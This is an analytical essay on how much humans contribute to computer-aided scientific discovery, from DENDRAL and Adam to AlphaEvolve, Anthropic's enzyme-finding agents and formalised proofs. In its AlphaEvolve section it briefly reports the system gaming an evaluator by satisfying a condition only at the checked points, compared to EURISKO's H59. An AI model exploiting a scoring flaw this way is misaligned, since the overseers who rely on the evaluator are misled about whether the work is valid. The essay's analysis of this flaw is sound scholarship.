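DENDRAL started from a molecule's mass spectrum and a count of its atoms. It looked for patterns that revealed parts of the structure, listed the structures that contained those parts, and then predicted a spectrum for each one to see which fitted the measurements best.

Bennett and colleagues give one of the rules for the first stage. A ketone contains a carbon atom with an oxygen atom attached, and this pair has a mass of 28. The molecule tends to break on one side of the pair or the other, and either way the detected fragment can include the pair. The masses of the two possible fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because the pair is counted twice. For example, the ketone 3-octanone has a mass of 128 and gives fragments of 57 and 99, which add up to 156. For one molecule with eight carbon atoms, rules like this cut the number of possible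 structures from 790 to 3.

These rules came from expert chemists. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 25 papers in chemistry journals that reported DENDRAL's results and the knowledge it had needed to get them. He wrote that when DENDRAL worked from instrument data, it rivalled experts only on the few molecular families his collaborators studied. On those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts.

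DENDRAL had much less chemical knowledge than an expert, and Bennett and colleagues attributed its performance to systematic search. Chemistry students used CONGEN, a later version of its structure generator, to check published work. In several cases it found other plausible structures that fitted the evidence as well as the published one. A chemist could use such a result immediately because it showed which alternatives still had to be ruled out.

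CONGEN, the part of DENDRAL that chemists used every day, was less autonomous than the original program because it did not interpret spectra. The chemist decided which fragments a molecule must or must not contain, and CONGEN listed every structure that met those conditions. It could also handle molecules with rings, which the original generator could not, so its popularity doesn't show that chemists preferred to do more of the reasoning themselves.

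### Meta-DENDRAL's new rules

Meta-DENDRAL typically began with the known structures and spectra of six to ten related molecules. For each peak in a spectrum, it listed the ways the molecule could have broken to produce a fragment of that mass. It then searched for general rules, starting with "any bond can break" and adding conditions that the evidence supported. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and revised those that predicted peaks missing from the data.

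A molecule can break in so many ways that the program's makers had to narrow them down with assumptions, such as that double bonds do not break and that no more than three bonds break at once. Chemists could change these assumptions or ask to see certain kinds of rules first. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that the program could therefore discover only rules "within a well-known framework".

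The rules it found for three families of steroids were still new to chemists, and a major chemistry journal published them in 1976. Feigenbaum reported that experts judged the rules excellent, but he did not say whether those experts were independent of the project. The rules could also be tested on spectra by checking whether they ranked the correct molecule above other candidates.

Neil Gray, who had written part of CONGEN, later challenged the project's reputation in *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, subtitled "The Myth and the Reality", though he accepted that DENDRAL had demonstrated the value of detailed knowledge. A journal asked someone at Stanford to review the paper. In a Stanford University (1987) memo, that person called Gray's conclusions "quite devastating" and asked Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Dennis Smith, who had all worked on DENDRAL, which of them would referee it. Buchanan and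 Lederberg (1988) replied in the same journal with *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs*.

DENDRAL was useful, but Walter (2020), in *The Robot Scientists Are Coming. But That's Not a Bad Thing*, reports that the original project ended because no group of chemists was invested enough to continue it.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries in already published papers. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), no publication had directly connected fish oil with Raynaud's before Swanson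 did in 1986.

Swanson's method was to look for an intermediate topic, such as blood viscosity, that links two groups of papers whose authors don't read or cite each other. He used computer searches to find the papers, but he read them and made the connection himself. Software that automated more of the process came later. The fish-oil hypothesis is therefore a success for his method, but only weak evidence about autonomous programs.

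Physicians could test Swanson's hypothesis without knowing how he had reached it. A small controlled trial published in 1989 supported part of it. Fish oil delayed symptoms in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, but not for those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

### Conjectures for mathematicians

In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz at the University of Houston developed Graffiti, a program that produced conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Fajtlowicz gave it a collection of graphs and a list of numerical properties. The program proposed inequalities between the properties and discarded those that were false for any graph in the collection. He then circulated the remaining conjectures for other mathematicians to prove or refute.

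One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two directly joined. In a graph of four points joined in a row, three pairs are one step apart, two pairs are two steps apart and one pair is three steps apart, so the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.67. The largest set with no two points directly joined has two points, so the conjecture holds for this graph. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, a survey by Valdés-Pérez, also notes that one of Fajtlowicz's conjectures led to a proof in the *Journal of Graph Theory*.

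Unlike AM's conjectures, Graffiti's were open questions that interested specialists, although neither program proved anything. Anybody could look for a counterexample, and a single one was enough to refute a conjecture.

Simon Colton's program HR, developed at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s, addressed some criticisms of AM. It built concepts with a small set of general rules and passed its conjectures to separate programs that looked for proofs and counterexamples. Colton could check whether HR's number sequences were new by looking them up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

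HR's best-known concept was the refactorable number, a number divisible by the number of divisors it has. Nine is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by three. The sequence appeared to be new because it was not in the encyclopedia, but two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name. As with AM's highly divisible numbers, the program had reached an idea that was new to its author but already known to others.

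### How Adam tested yeast genes

Adam was an automated laboratory about the size of an office cubicle. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University built it to find which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists called an enzyme an orphan enzyme if they knew that its reaction took place in yeast but not which gene was responsible.

The group gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, and a database of genes from many organisms. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it formed hypotheses:

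1. Find an enzyme in the model that has no yeast gene assigned to it.
2. Look up the genes that produce this enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
4. Propose each close match as a possible source of the yeast enzyme.

Adam found a brown rat gene for an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, and three similar genes in yeast. Biologists already used this kind of sequence search, so the basic idea behind the hypotheses came from people. Adam applied the search to one enzyme after another and then carried out the experiments.

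To test whether a gene was responsible for an enzyme, Adam grew yeast without that gene alongside ordinary yeast, with and without chemicals connected to the enzyme's reaction. If the gene was responsible, the chemicals should affect the two strains differently. Adam measured how much light passed through each culture and used the readings to plot the yeast's growth, so its evidence about genes and enzymes was indirect. It could start about 1,000 experiments a day, and the study produced 6.6 million readings.

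### Twenty hypotheses

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The researchers then searched the literature for earlier evidence and tested three of the genes by hand. Their published results fall into the groups below. A growth result counts as significant if the probability of getting one at least as strong by chance was less than 5 percent.

| Outcome | Hypotheses | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
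| No earlier evidence, significant result | 12 | 2 |
| No earlier evidence, result not significant | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier evidence, significant result | 5 | 1 |
| Earlier evidence, result not significant | 1 | 0 |
| Probably wrong, despite a significant result | 1 | 0 |

The claim that Adam made 12 discoveries is based on the first row. The six hypotheses with earlier evidence were not discoveries. Adam had classed those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. These hypotheses were still a useful check on the method, because Adam did not have the earlier evidence and its experiments agreed with that evidence in five of the six cases.

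King's group wrote that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's conclusions. The researchers purified the proteins from three genes and measured whether each carried out the proposed reaction, which was a more direct test than Adam's growth measurements. But all three genes were candidates for the same lysine enzyme, and one already had support in the literature, so the manual tests confirmed only two of the 12 new matches. The other ten depended on Adam's measurements.

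A significant result was good evidence that removing a gene affected growth, but not that Adam had the right explanation. Adam was probably wrong to conclude that a gene called BCY1 produces the enzyme glutaminase, even though the growth evidence for this was among the strongest in the study. Sparkes and colleagues explain that BCY1 helps regulate metabolism, which could have caused the same changes in growth, though they add that the gene might do both jobs. Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation, so Adam could not consider this alternative. By contrast, one of the two new matches that the researchers confirmed by hand had the weakest growth evidence of the 12.

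King later gave slightly different numbers. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, he wrote that Adam had experimentally confirmed all 20 hypotheses, of which seven were already known, one appeared wrong and 12 were new. In the original results, two of the 20 were not significant and only six had earlier support. Both versions report 12 new findings, but the later one makes Adam's experiments sound more successful than they were.

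He also wrote that nobody had reported a mistake in the two years since publication. But as far as he knew, no other group had tried to reproduce the results, so the lack of reported mistakes was weak evidence.

Later work suggests that Adam did not settle which yeast genes encode the lysine enzyme. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases*, published in 2022, describes two yeast genes whose enzymes act on the relevant chemical. One is the gene among Adam's three that already had support, and the other is a gene Adam did not propose. *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, from 2023, still calls the enzyme "poorly known" and counts two versions in yeast. Neither paper refutes the manual tests, because a protein can carry out a reaction in a test tube without being the cell's main way of doing it.

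### How autonomous was Adam?

Adam worked autonomously only after its model and equipment were in place. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that people had also engineered its search space in advance. They decided that a hypothesis would pair a yeast gene with an orphan enzyme, and Adam chose the pairs.

Adam also needed practical help. King admitted in Scientific American that his team could not simply set Adam up and come back several weeks later to read its conclusions. The hardware and software often broke down, and people had to help the software modules work together. Repairing a robot arm is very different from suggesting a hypothesis, but helping the modules work together could have affected the results, depending on what that help involved.

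People also did some of the interpretation afterwards. The University of Cambridge credited two of its scientists with working out why biologists had missed the genes that Adam identified. The researchers explained that several genes have overlapping functions and some enzymes catalyse more than one reaction.

Adam's team documented unusually clearly who had done what. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* has separate records for each of Adam's 20 studies and for the manual work. It also lists every human author's contribution and credits the automated experiments to Adam. These records are much better evidence than Lenat's edited account of AM's run, although they can't replace repeating the experiments independently.

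Some critics thought "scientist" was too strong a word for Adam. In *Should we make way for the robots and leave the lab?* (Whittock, 2009), Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, calls Adam an autonomous laboratory that could save time and money but is "cautious about calling it a robot scientist". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes further: "Machines don't discover. People discover, and people design machines to help them discover." On Harnad's view, no experimental result could show that a machine had made a discovery, so the disagreement is about what "discovery" means. Sharkey's objection depends more on what Adam did, and it might not apply to a machine that chose its own research questions.

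The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams objected to the kind of science involved. Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), in *Make way for robot scientists*, took them to be claiming that routine science adds little to knowledge and that no mechanism could automate revolutionary science. The Adam team replied that the first claim dismisses most of science. They agreed that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science, but argued that ability in science is a continuum, as it is in chess, where computers gradually improved until they played at world-championship level.

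The reply is convincing about routine science, since finding the gene for an enzyme is worthwhile even if it changes no theory. The chess comparison was weaker evidence in 2009, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a scientist may have to decide what counts as a good question. King's group called Adam's discoveries modest but not trivial, which fairly describes the 12 matches if they are correct.

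### What the successful cases had in common

The most useful results came with narrow claims. Feigenbaum stated the limits of DENDRAL's expertise, Swanson proposed one treatment for one condition, and each of Graffiti's conjectures was a single inequality. Adam's individual results were just as specific, but its makers also presented it as the first machine to discover scientific knowledge autonomously. Most public criticism was about that broader claim, not the results on yeast genes.

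People outside the project could also check the results, but King knew of no other biologists who had tested Adam's matches, even though they had the strains and methods to do so. Graffiti did much better on this count because mathematicians wanted to solve its conjectures for their own sake. Other researchers need a reason to check a program's output as well as the ability to do so.

Openness about human input does less to distinguish the programs that produced useful results. Lenat was frank about much of what he contributed to AM, and BACON's developers acknowledged choosing data that fitted Kepler's law. Their openness helped critics assess the programs but did not make the results more useful to mathematicians or physicists.

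Langley, who wrote BACON, later surveyed computer-aided discoveries that had produced new scientific knowledge and found that people had influenced them at nearly every stage. People formulated the problem, designed the representation, prepared the data, adjusted the program, and selected and interpreted its output. DENDRAL and Adam were typical in this respect. A discovery can be real even when people contributed a lot to it, but their contribution limits how much of it can be credited to the program.

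These programs differed most clearly from AM and BACON in producing results that were new to experts. Valdés-Pérez, who wrote a chemistry program called MECHEM, argued in a later survey that a discovery program's output should be novel, interesting, plausible and intelligible to specialists. He also proposed judging programs by how they achieve these qualities. Exhaustive search, for instance, can produce novelty because people tend to overlook possibilities. CONGEN used it to find alternatives to published structures. Filtering conjectures against known examples, as Graffiti did, makes them more plausible.

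HR is the exception on novelty, because at least its best-known concept had already been defined. Colton had a better way of checking than Lenat did, but the encyclopedia he used did not include the earlier definition. A similar gap in Adam's database made five enzymes look like orphans when they were not. In both cases, searching one reference source was not enough to establish that a result was new.

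## How much do people still supply in current AI research systems?

King's group decided before Adam ran any experiments that each of the robot's hypotheses would pair a yeast gene with an orphan enzyme. Systems built on language models have no such template, and they can do work that Adam's makers had to do themselves. People still do a great deal, but how much depends on the stage of research. A system may need no help with one stage and a lot with another, whether that is choosing a problem, setting the search space, writing the evaluator, steering the run or recognising a result worth reporting.

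### Who picks the problem?

In most cases, people still choose the problems. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve computer programs, is one of the best-documented examples. For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematicians Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. The mathematicians chose the problems, and they needed ones where a computer could score an attempt. Graffiti, which proposed its own conjectures in the 1980s, did more to choose its own problems than AlphaEvolve does.

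Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its system more freedom in a biology project it made public in September 2026. Its scientists asked AI agents (language models that use tools to work through a task) to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that they chose this family as a test case. They made this choice knowing that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and with RNA from the same stretch of DNA, so there was a good chance of finding something nearby. Within that assignment, the agents set themselves smaller problems and opened new tasks as they went.

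### What AlphaEvolve's users set up

AlphaEvolve's users define much of its search space and usually write its evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs it has so far and puts them into a prompt.
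3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best working programs to its collection and goes back to step 2.

The starting program is typically a naive solution. To stop one early successful program from taking over the collection, AlphaEvolve can evolve several populations separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

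The kissing number problem, on which AlphaEvolve improved a record, illustrates what writing an evaluator involves. The problem asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table the answer is six, but in most higher dimensions nobody knows the maximum. If every ball has a radius of 1, the centres of the outer balls must be exactly 2 from the centre of the central ball and at least 2 from each other. An evaluator can check these distances and count the balls.

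A simple evaluator would give zero to any arrangement with an overlap, which is correct but gives a search little guidance. Seven coins spaced evenly around an eighth overlap only a little, with neighbouring centres about 1.74 radii apart, but they would score the same as seven coins piled on one spot. A user could instead subtract a penalty for the total overlap, so that near misses rank above arrangements with larger overlaps and the search has something to improve. Seven coins will never fit, but in eleven dimensions a near miss might be worth repairing. Either evaluator can be used to identify a correct answer, but the second also depends on a person's judgement of what counts as progress.

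For many problems, Georgiev and colleagues also chose to ask for a program that searches for a good arrangement within a fixed time, rather than one that builds it directly. They scored each program on the best arrangement it found. The language model is slow and uses a lot of compute, but a single suggestion from it could then lead to a huge number of trials that each used little. AlphaEvolve was in effect searching for heuristics, as Lenat had wanted EURISKO to do.

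The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours to set up a problem. They found that it did much better when the user knew the subject, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. They also had to watch for loopholes. If a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points, AlphaEvolve could satisfy it at those points and violate it between them. EURISKO's H59 got its high Worth from the same kind of flaw, and a person had to notice the problem in both cases.

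*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who needed much longer, spending "significant effort over many months" to find the constraints and rewards that best guided it to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible, because a mathematician can write a first evaluator in an afternoon for a problem that is already precise but may need many runs to learn what it fails to rule out. Reporting only the final evaluator omits that work, much as Lenat's printed list of heuristics omitted most of the 600 hours he spent modifying and testing AM.

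Some systems need no custom evaluator. People write a proof checker once, and it applies the same rules to every theorem. A laboratory experiment can also take the place of a custom evaluator. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested proteins that Claude models had designed to bind to particular targets, and released the sequences and measurements. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

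In the enzyme project, the agents did most of the evaluating. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed its work. This review takes the place of a human evaluator, but it is a weaker test than a proof checker because both agents ran on the same model and could miss the same errors.

### Why AlphaEvolve is not AM in Python

AlphaEvolve and AM both change programs, test the results and build on the ones that do well. The representation matters in both. AM could get from equality to numbers by deleting a line of Lisp, and AlphaEvolve's results depend on whether its programs build an arrangement or search for one. These similarities might suggest that Lenat's second explanation applies again, and that the credit belongs to whoever made the programming language suit the problem.

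The comparison does not extend to how the changes are produced. AM altered code by fixed methods that took little account of what the code was for and worked well only on short definitions. A language model has learned which changes tend to make sense from an enormous amount of human writing, including programs and mathematics, whereas Lenat had to build that sort of knowledge into AM. The model can rewrite a whole function and adjust everything that depends on it.

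Nobody built the model's representation for one particular field, either. AlphaEvolve has worked on geometry, matrix multiplication and software for computing with encrypted data, with the same language models making the changes. A lucky match like the one between Lisp and elementary mathematics can't explain results in so many areas.

This makes AlphaEvolve a more general system than AM without reducing the human contribution, which is now spread over millions of writers. Lenat could thank McCarthy and Church by name, but nobody can list the people whose methods went into a particular suggestion from a language model. This hardly matters for ordinary techniques, which human mathematicians also learn from others, but it matters much more if the training text contained the answer.

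In the original AlphaEvolve paper, published in May 2025, Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind did test how much some parts of the system contribute, using the sort of ablation that Lenat put off. On matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, AlphaEvolve did worse without the evolutionary cycle, without the background information in the prompts, or with only a smaller language model. So the search, the model's learned knowledge, and some of what people put into the prompts all contributed.

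### 950 agents and an unpublished thesis

A person can also affect a result during the run by telling the system to drop one line of work and pursue another. Several current systems need little of this guidance. *Speak to a Protein* mentions Kosmos, which on its own reads thousands of papers and runs tens of thousands of lines of analysis code over several hours. Google DeepMind's Aletheia has produced several mathematics papers with minimal human intervention. Anthropic made a similar claim of little human intervention for its enzyme project, and biologists challenged that claim within days.

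Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes the run. The scientists wrote one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Agents then worked without human input for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

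One report came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The DNA belonged to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Before reporting the pattern, according to Constantin, the agent counted the copies, looked for similar arrangements in known systems and checked published research. The pattern resembled the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, evenly spaced repeats separate stored guide sequences. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

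Yoon and colleagues argue that this is more than a faster version of existing software. A conventional program sorts sequences by features its programmers listed in advance, so it misses anything odd that isn't on the list. People can notice such things but can't read billions of sequences. If the agent noticed the repeats without anyone telling it to look for them, it went beyond a conventional search space, although people still chose the database and the enzyme family.

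Anthropic's own descriptions of the human role are not quite consistent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the company's announcement limited its scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a second phase, after the agents filed their reports, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Lenat's claim that AM received "no help from the user" had the same problem.

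Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised the more serious challenge. He said he first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and that he and his colleagues had studied them for four years. The team called the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre told the New York Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

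Anthropic answered that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre later told CNN that drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

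One possibility Mestre has raised is that his data reached the model through training. Anthropic denies this, but outsiders can't inspect the training data, and they can't compare the two findings in detail while his work is unpublished. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show the agent examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This is good evidence that the agent saw the pattern in the data and did not simply recall a description, but it can't entirely rule out that something in training made the pattern seem more worth pursuing.

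The second possibility, that people steered the project more than the announcement implied, has better support. The scientists chose an enzyme family that often has interesting neighbours, and they directed the later analysis. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six people who signed the report are senior molecular biologists, and called such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts". This is consistent with the narrower claim that nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours. Publishing the exact brief, and any earlier ones the team tried and dropped, would show how much of the idea the brief already contained.

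Whether a system found something independently is a separate question from whether it was first. Ramanujan had defined highly divisible numbers sixty years before AM did, but AM still reached them without Lenat's help. If Mestre's team found the array a year earlier, Anthropic can't claim to be the first to see the repeats, but Claude could still have found the array independently.

Biologists also disagreed about whether noticing the array was the important part. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8 percent of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection,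 but they have not shown that the enzyme is active. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents' use of their own judgement was a real change, but added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

People did all of Anthropic's laboratory work on ART and decided what to test. People did less of this work in another project. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory, so that the model could design experiments, see the results and design the next ones.

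Interpreting data can also take very little steering if the task is well defined. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence prompt and the raw files from a contract laboratory's analysis of chemical compounds. The model returned its results in 23 and 19 minutes and reported a purity of 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 percent. Describing the human input as "a two-sentence prompt" is far more informative than calling it "high-level direction". As *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* argues, what matters is whether people's "contribution is visible", not whether they are present.

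### Two very long proofs

It was clearer who was in charge of two large mathematical projects in 2026. Both were formalisations, which turn a proof written for human readers into one that a proof checker can verify line by line. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

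The company Axiom Math followed with the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

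People supplied a lot here. They chose two theorems that mathematicians had already proved. The agents had to work out every step the published proofs left out, write it in a formal language, and fix the errors in the published arguments. This is a huge amount of difficult work, but it is different from finding a proof in the first place, and neither company conflated the two.

"Directed" could mean anything from dividing the proof into parts and assigning them to agents to supplying the missing idea whenever an agent gets stuck. With a log of the director's messages, readers could tell which the director did. Even without a log, the disclosure is useful because readers know from the start that the agents did not run the project alone.

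### 26 percent and 88 percent

AI companies have also begun to estimate how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

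Google DeepMind and Anthropic counted different things, so subtracting 88 from 100 to get 12 does not show that AI does about half as much of the research at Google DeepMind as at Anthropic.

| Figure | What the company counted | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26% | Research and development work | Claude led it, with people supervising |
| Google DeepMind, about 88% | Code changes | A person had to steer or contribute |
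| Anthropic, over 90% | Code contributions | Claude wrote the code |

An AI system could plan a project and make 50 code changes, 44 of which a person then corrects. An assessor could reasonably say that the AI led the project, so all of it would count towards a figure like Anthropic's. By Google DeepMind's measure, 88 percent of the changes needed a person. Both descriptions can be true because an AI can lead a project and still need help with most of the changes it makes.

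The last row of the table comes from an October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Earlier in the year the figure was 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing the code is the easiest of the three standards to meet, since a person may have decided exactly what the code should do. Google DeepMind's AI also wrote most of its production code, while people were involved in nearly nine out of ten changes. In one future Anthropic has described, AI development is largely automated but people still set its direction. The share of code written by AI would not show whether people were still setting that direction.

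Another weakness of Anthropic's 26 percent figure is that its own models did the rating. They might give Claude too much credit for work that a person planned in an unrecorded conversation or meeting, or they might give it too little. People could rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings, and the difference would show how far to trust the figure. The rise from under 1 percent in February is more convincing than the 26 percent itself. If the method stayed the same, a consistent bias would affect both months and would be unlikely to produce such a large rise on its own. Lenat gave neither a method for his 60/40 split nor an earlier figure to compare it with.

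### Testing one stage alone

Estimates for a whole company mix all the stages together, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) specifically tests the ability to choose experiments. People and models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Programming skill therefore gave participants little advantage, and differences in outcome mostly reflected how well they chose experiments and used the results.

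Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each problem. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments, needing about 43 hours of computing for what took the best expert 100. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Lenat thought heuristics mattered most in choosing what to try next, and his evidence for AM came from a few runs that he judged himself. TasteVal is a far better test because it compares models with people and holds the rest of the work constant. It shows that people are no longer needed to choose experiments on problems of this kind, and that a model may choose them better. But people still set the eight problems, so the result does not show whether a model would choose good problems.

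Anthropic could have narrowed the argument about ART with a similar test, by giving biologists the same database and brief, plus a coding agent, and counting how many reached the array. If several did so quickly, that would suggest the result was largely due to the choice of enzyme family. If none did, the agents' judgement would look more impressive.

### Does human input matter if the proof is right?

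There is a good objection to this accounting of what people supply, and the clearest example comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

When you rotate a ball, the points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace because the rotation never moves a point out of it. The problem was whether something similar always exists in a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions. One operation in such a space moves each number in an endless list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It turns any list that starts with zero into another list that starts with zero, so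 those lists form an invariant subspace.

For decades, nobody knew whether every such operation has one besides the trivial ones, the single point zero and the whole space. (The operation has to be linear and bounded, meaning it respects addition and scaling and stretches things by at most a fixed factor.) The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operation that has only the trivial ones. One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

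If somebody at Anthropic had given the model the main idea, the counterexample would be just as good. A mathematician who wants to use the result has no reason to care who thought of it, and the proof checkers accept or reject each step without information about its source. Human input affects whether the system can be said to have worked by itself and who signs the paper, but not whether the theorem is correct. Critics who dismiss a correct result because people helped make the opposite mistake to a company that calls a joint result autonomous.

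Using a famous problem also removes some of the usual doubts about autonomy. Mathematicians had chosen the problem long before, so picking it took no special insight. They had also fixed what would count as an answer, so nobody had to sift through hundreds of outputs for one that looked interesting, as Lenat did when he named the concepts he recognised. People still need to check that the formal statement matches the famous one. AM's "Goldbach's conjecture", for example, was trivially true as stated in the trace. But any specialist can do this check for a short, well-known statement. The remaining questions are how people steered the run and whether they supplied any of the ideas.

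Whether the model worked alone still matters for predicting what such systems will do next. If it found the counterexample on its own, such systems may solve other problems of similar difficulty without specialists, but if a specialist had to suggest the construction, progress will depend partly on how many specialists are available.

In laboratory science, the result is harder to separate from the human input. No checker can confirm that ART is an important system, and its importance depends on experiments that people have yet to choose and run.

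## Are the reported discoveries new?

The early programs mostly rediscovered known ideas. But Lenat listed the concepts AM started with, and readers could see that prime numbers were not among them, so AM must have constructed the idea during the run, possibly with help.

It is hard to rule out that a language model took a reported discovery from published work. Its training text includes much of the scientific literature, and outsiders usually can't search that text. Even if they could, they might miss a published idea that the model had put into different words or notation. Many systems also search the web while they work.

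A result that looks new may turn out to be:

- a copy of published work, often in different words
- a combination of published parts that nobody had put together
- an answer from a source that specialists had forgotten or never noticed
- new to everyone

A discovery can be useful without being entirely new, and only a copy is worthless. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome combined published parts and gave physicians a hypothesis to test. Finding a forgotten proof saves mathematicians from looking for another one. Almost every new proof uses known techniques, which blurs the boundary between a combination and something entirely new, so a discovery should be judged by how much work was left once somebody had the parts.

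### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters before he died in 1996. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

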